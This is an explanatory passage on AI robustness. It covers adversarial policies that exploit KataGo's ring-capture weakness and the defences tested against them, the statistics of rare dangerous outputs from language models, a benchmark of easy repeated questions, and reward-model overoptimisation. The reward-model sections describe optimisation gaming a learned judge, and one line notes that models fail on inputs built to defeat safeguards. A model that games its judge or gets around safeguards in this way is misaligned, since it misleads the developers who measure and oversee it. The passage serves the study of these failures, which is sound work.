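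The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without looking ahead. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the patched program found a more serious weakness.

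The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture, when it's too late to save the stones. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

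Amateurs can easily beat this attacker, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned its strategy from records of its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional could beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy against several leading programs.

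Every position in these games was legal, and KataGo's own moves helped to create it. Nobody made these positions by slightly altering an existing input, so there is no perturbation budget or original input to compare with. In this respect the failures resemble those in the task with two spheres, where the search found errors among inputs that the test itself could have drawn. Ordinary play seldom leads to such positions. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

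The losses are hard to excuse as failures of performance that hide an underlying competence, since an hour of computation per move didn't prevent most of them. They show that KataGo can't reliably tell whether a ring of stones is safe, which beginners can learn to do, but this is only one part of Go, and the losses don't show that KataGo can't play the game. A win rate against ordinary opponents combines many such abilities and gives little weight to those that ordinary games rarely test.

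### Defences against the previous attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers, much as researchers test image defences with adaptive attacks.

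In another defence, the team trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it, in each of nine rounds. The remaining defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this leads it to evaluate large groups by a local rule that fails when the groups form rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly.

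| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the effective attacks were new versions of the ring trick, slightly different in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to deal with, but the defended programs didn't generalise from one to the next. The 91% in the table comes from an unrelated trick. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule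 forbids, so it had the information it needed.

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine-round contest.

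Robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go. The attacker has few options at each turn, and a program that played perfectly would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so Go doesn't have the conflict between standard and robust accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues built into their invented task. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore strategies it would never use. They didn't test that explanation, but the vulnerability of their transformer program is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks are the cause.

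### What 3,000 clean trials allow

Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat their safeguards. With enough users, however, a model can fail without anyone trying to make it fail.

Suppose a developer tries a language model on 3,000 random requests and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95% level:

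$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from the test. Lowering the upper limit to one expected failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

If a model failed on one request in a million, a test of 3,000 requests would find no failures 99.7% of the time, but ten million uses would produce ten failures on average. The test-set guarantee would still hold, since the measured accuracy of 100% is extremely close to the true accuracy. But the guarantee isn't precise enough when a single failure could do great harm.

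### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A test can yield more information if it records how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a safe answer can occasionally get a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. They can therefore detect a one-in-a-million risk even if the model has never given the dangerous answer.

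Most of the risk usually comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, and a larger number of requests will include more extreme ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. On suitable scales this is a straight line, which they extend to the number of requests expected in use. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect this shape, though it allows others.

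For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The left-hand side of the formula has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the forecasts are as follows.

| Requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request |
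|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably have seen no failures, but could still predict that a million requests would include one request that fails about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another language model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, the average error was still large, a factor of about 50, but a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with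 34% for the new one. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Total risk can be high even if no single request is especially risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 86%. The new method also forecast this total risk better, though its forecasts from 1,000 requests were still off by a factor of about 20 on average.

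Like Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to a network's nearest error, these forecasts depend on an assumption about shape, here the shape of a curve. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas popular models receive billions a day. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. The forecast no longer applies when a user keeps adjusting a request until it works, because those requests come from a different source.

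### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Averages can also hide common failures. In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wanted to measure whether a model that can answer such a question does so every time. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model attempts each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

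The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the 16-answer measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. The weakest model scored 18.6% on families.

Some drop was inevitable, because 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. If Astra's mistakes had been spread randomly across its answers, it would have passed 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It passed far more, so its mistakes must cluster in a small share of them. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this clustering. Users who depend on one of those families will see the model fail repeatedly, even if users who never need them find it almost perfectly reliable.

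The clustering of errors also complicates a warning in Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, that small error rates compound over the steps of a long task. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail a 23-step task more often than not. On a task that repeats one kind of step, the model could do much better or much worse, depending on whether it is weak at that step.

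The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions limits what the scores show. They wrote new questions in May and June 2026 and gave each one four times to each of five models. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. At least three of four human raters had correctly answered each original question in the final set.

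A filter like this can raise an error rate more than tenfold. Suppose that models err once in 1,000 attempts on 95% of easy questions and once in five attempts on the other 5%. Their average error rate is about 1.1%. If the filter keeps every question that produces at least one mistake in 20 answers, it will keep about 2% of the first group and 99% of the second. Nearly three-quarters of the questions it keeps will then come from the second group, and the same models' error rate on the collection will be about 14.5%.

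So leading models probably fail on a much smaller share of everyday question families than the exam's one in seven, but we can't tell from the exam how much smaller. The filter could also affect the ranking. Two of the five models that helped to select the questions were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If new models tend to share their predecessors' weaknesses, as similar image networks share errors, the selection would disadvantage Google's and Anthropic's models somewhat more than OpenAI's.

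Selection doesn't weaken the conclusion that these failures exist. Models that can help prove new theorems still misread simple pictures, and high scores on hard tests don't rule this out. The failures were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% involved positions, directions or paths in a picture and another 23% involved miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

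People did less well on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best five models. That figure can't be compared with the models' 85.8%, which requires 16 correct answers. People who miscount mugs have usually been careless, and nobody concludes that they can't count. Asking a model the same thing in several ways is useful because one would want to know whether it fails on the variants too before concluding that it can't count.

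### Searching against a learned judge

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, or they generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods search for answers with high scores, and some of these will be answers that the reward model overrates.

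Suppose a judge scores answers accurately except for one in 10,000, which is bad but scores above all the good ones. The chance that a bad answer wins then increases with the number of answers being compared.

| Answers compared | Chance that the winner is a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The judge is the same in every row, with 99.99% accuracy on ordinary answers. A test on 3,000 random answers would turn up no errors about three times in four. Nobody in this example is trying to fool the judge, yet a long enough search almost always ends at one of its mistakes. Whether a rare error matters therefore depends on both how often the judge errs and how the developer uses it.

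*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect. Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on these imitations. Up to a point, the answers' gold-standard scores rose too, but further optimisation lowered them, which the researchers called overoptimisation. It occurred both when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning and when they picked whichever of many answers an imitation scored highest.

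For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model's answers from those it gave at the start (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *α* and *β* depend on the judge. The curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). If it continues to hold, the whole improvement has disappeared at a distance *e*, or about 2.7, times as large. A developer who watches only the judge's score can't see the peak, because that score can keep rising after the true quality has begun to fall.

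The gold standard was a network, so the experiment didn't directly measure how people would judge the answers. Separately trained image classifiers often share errors, and two reward models might too. If so, the gold standard would overrate some of the same bad answers as the model trained to imitate it, and people would notice the decline earlier than the experiment suggests.

Some newer methods leave out the separate judge and train the language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods. The study used GPT-4 instead of human raters to compare the answers, and the 2022 formula fitted the results surprisingly well. Some models had learned to favour longer answers, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

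More human comparisons should produce a better judge, but it is harder to say how much further a developer could then safely optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use those results to calculate how many comparisons they need before they start the search.
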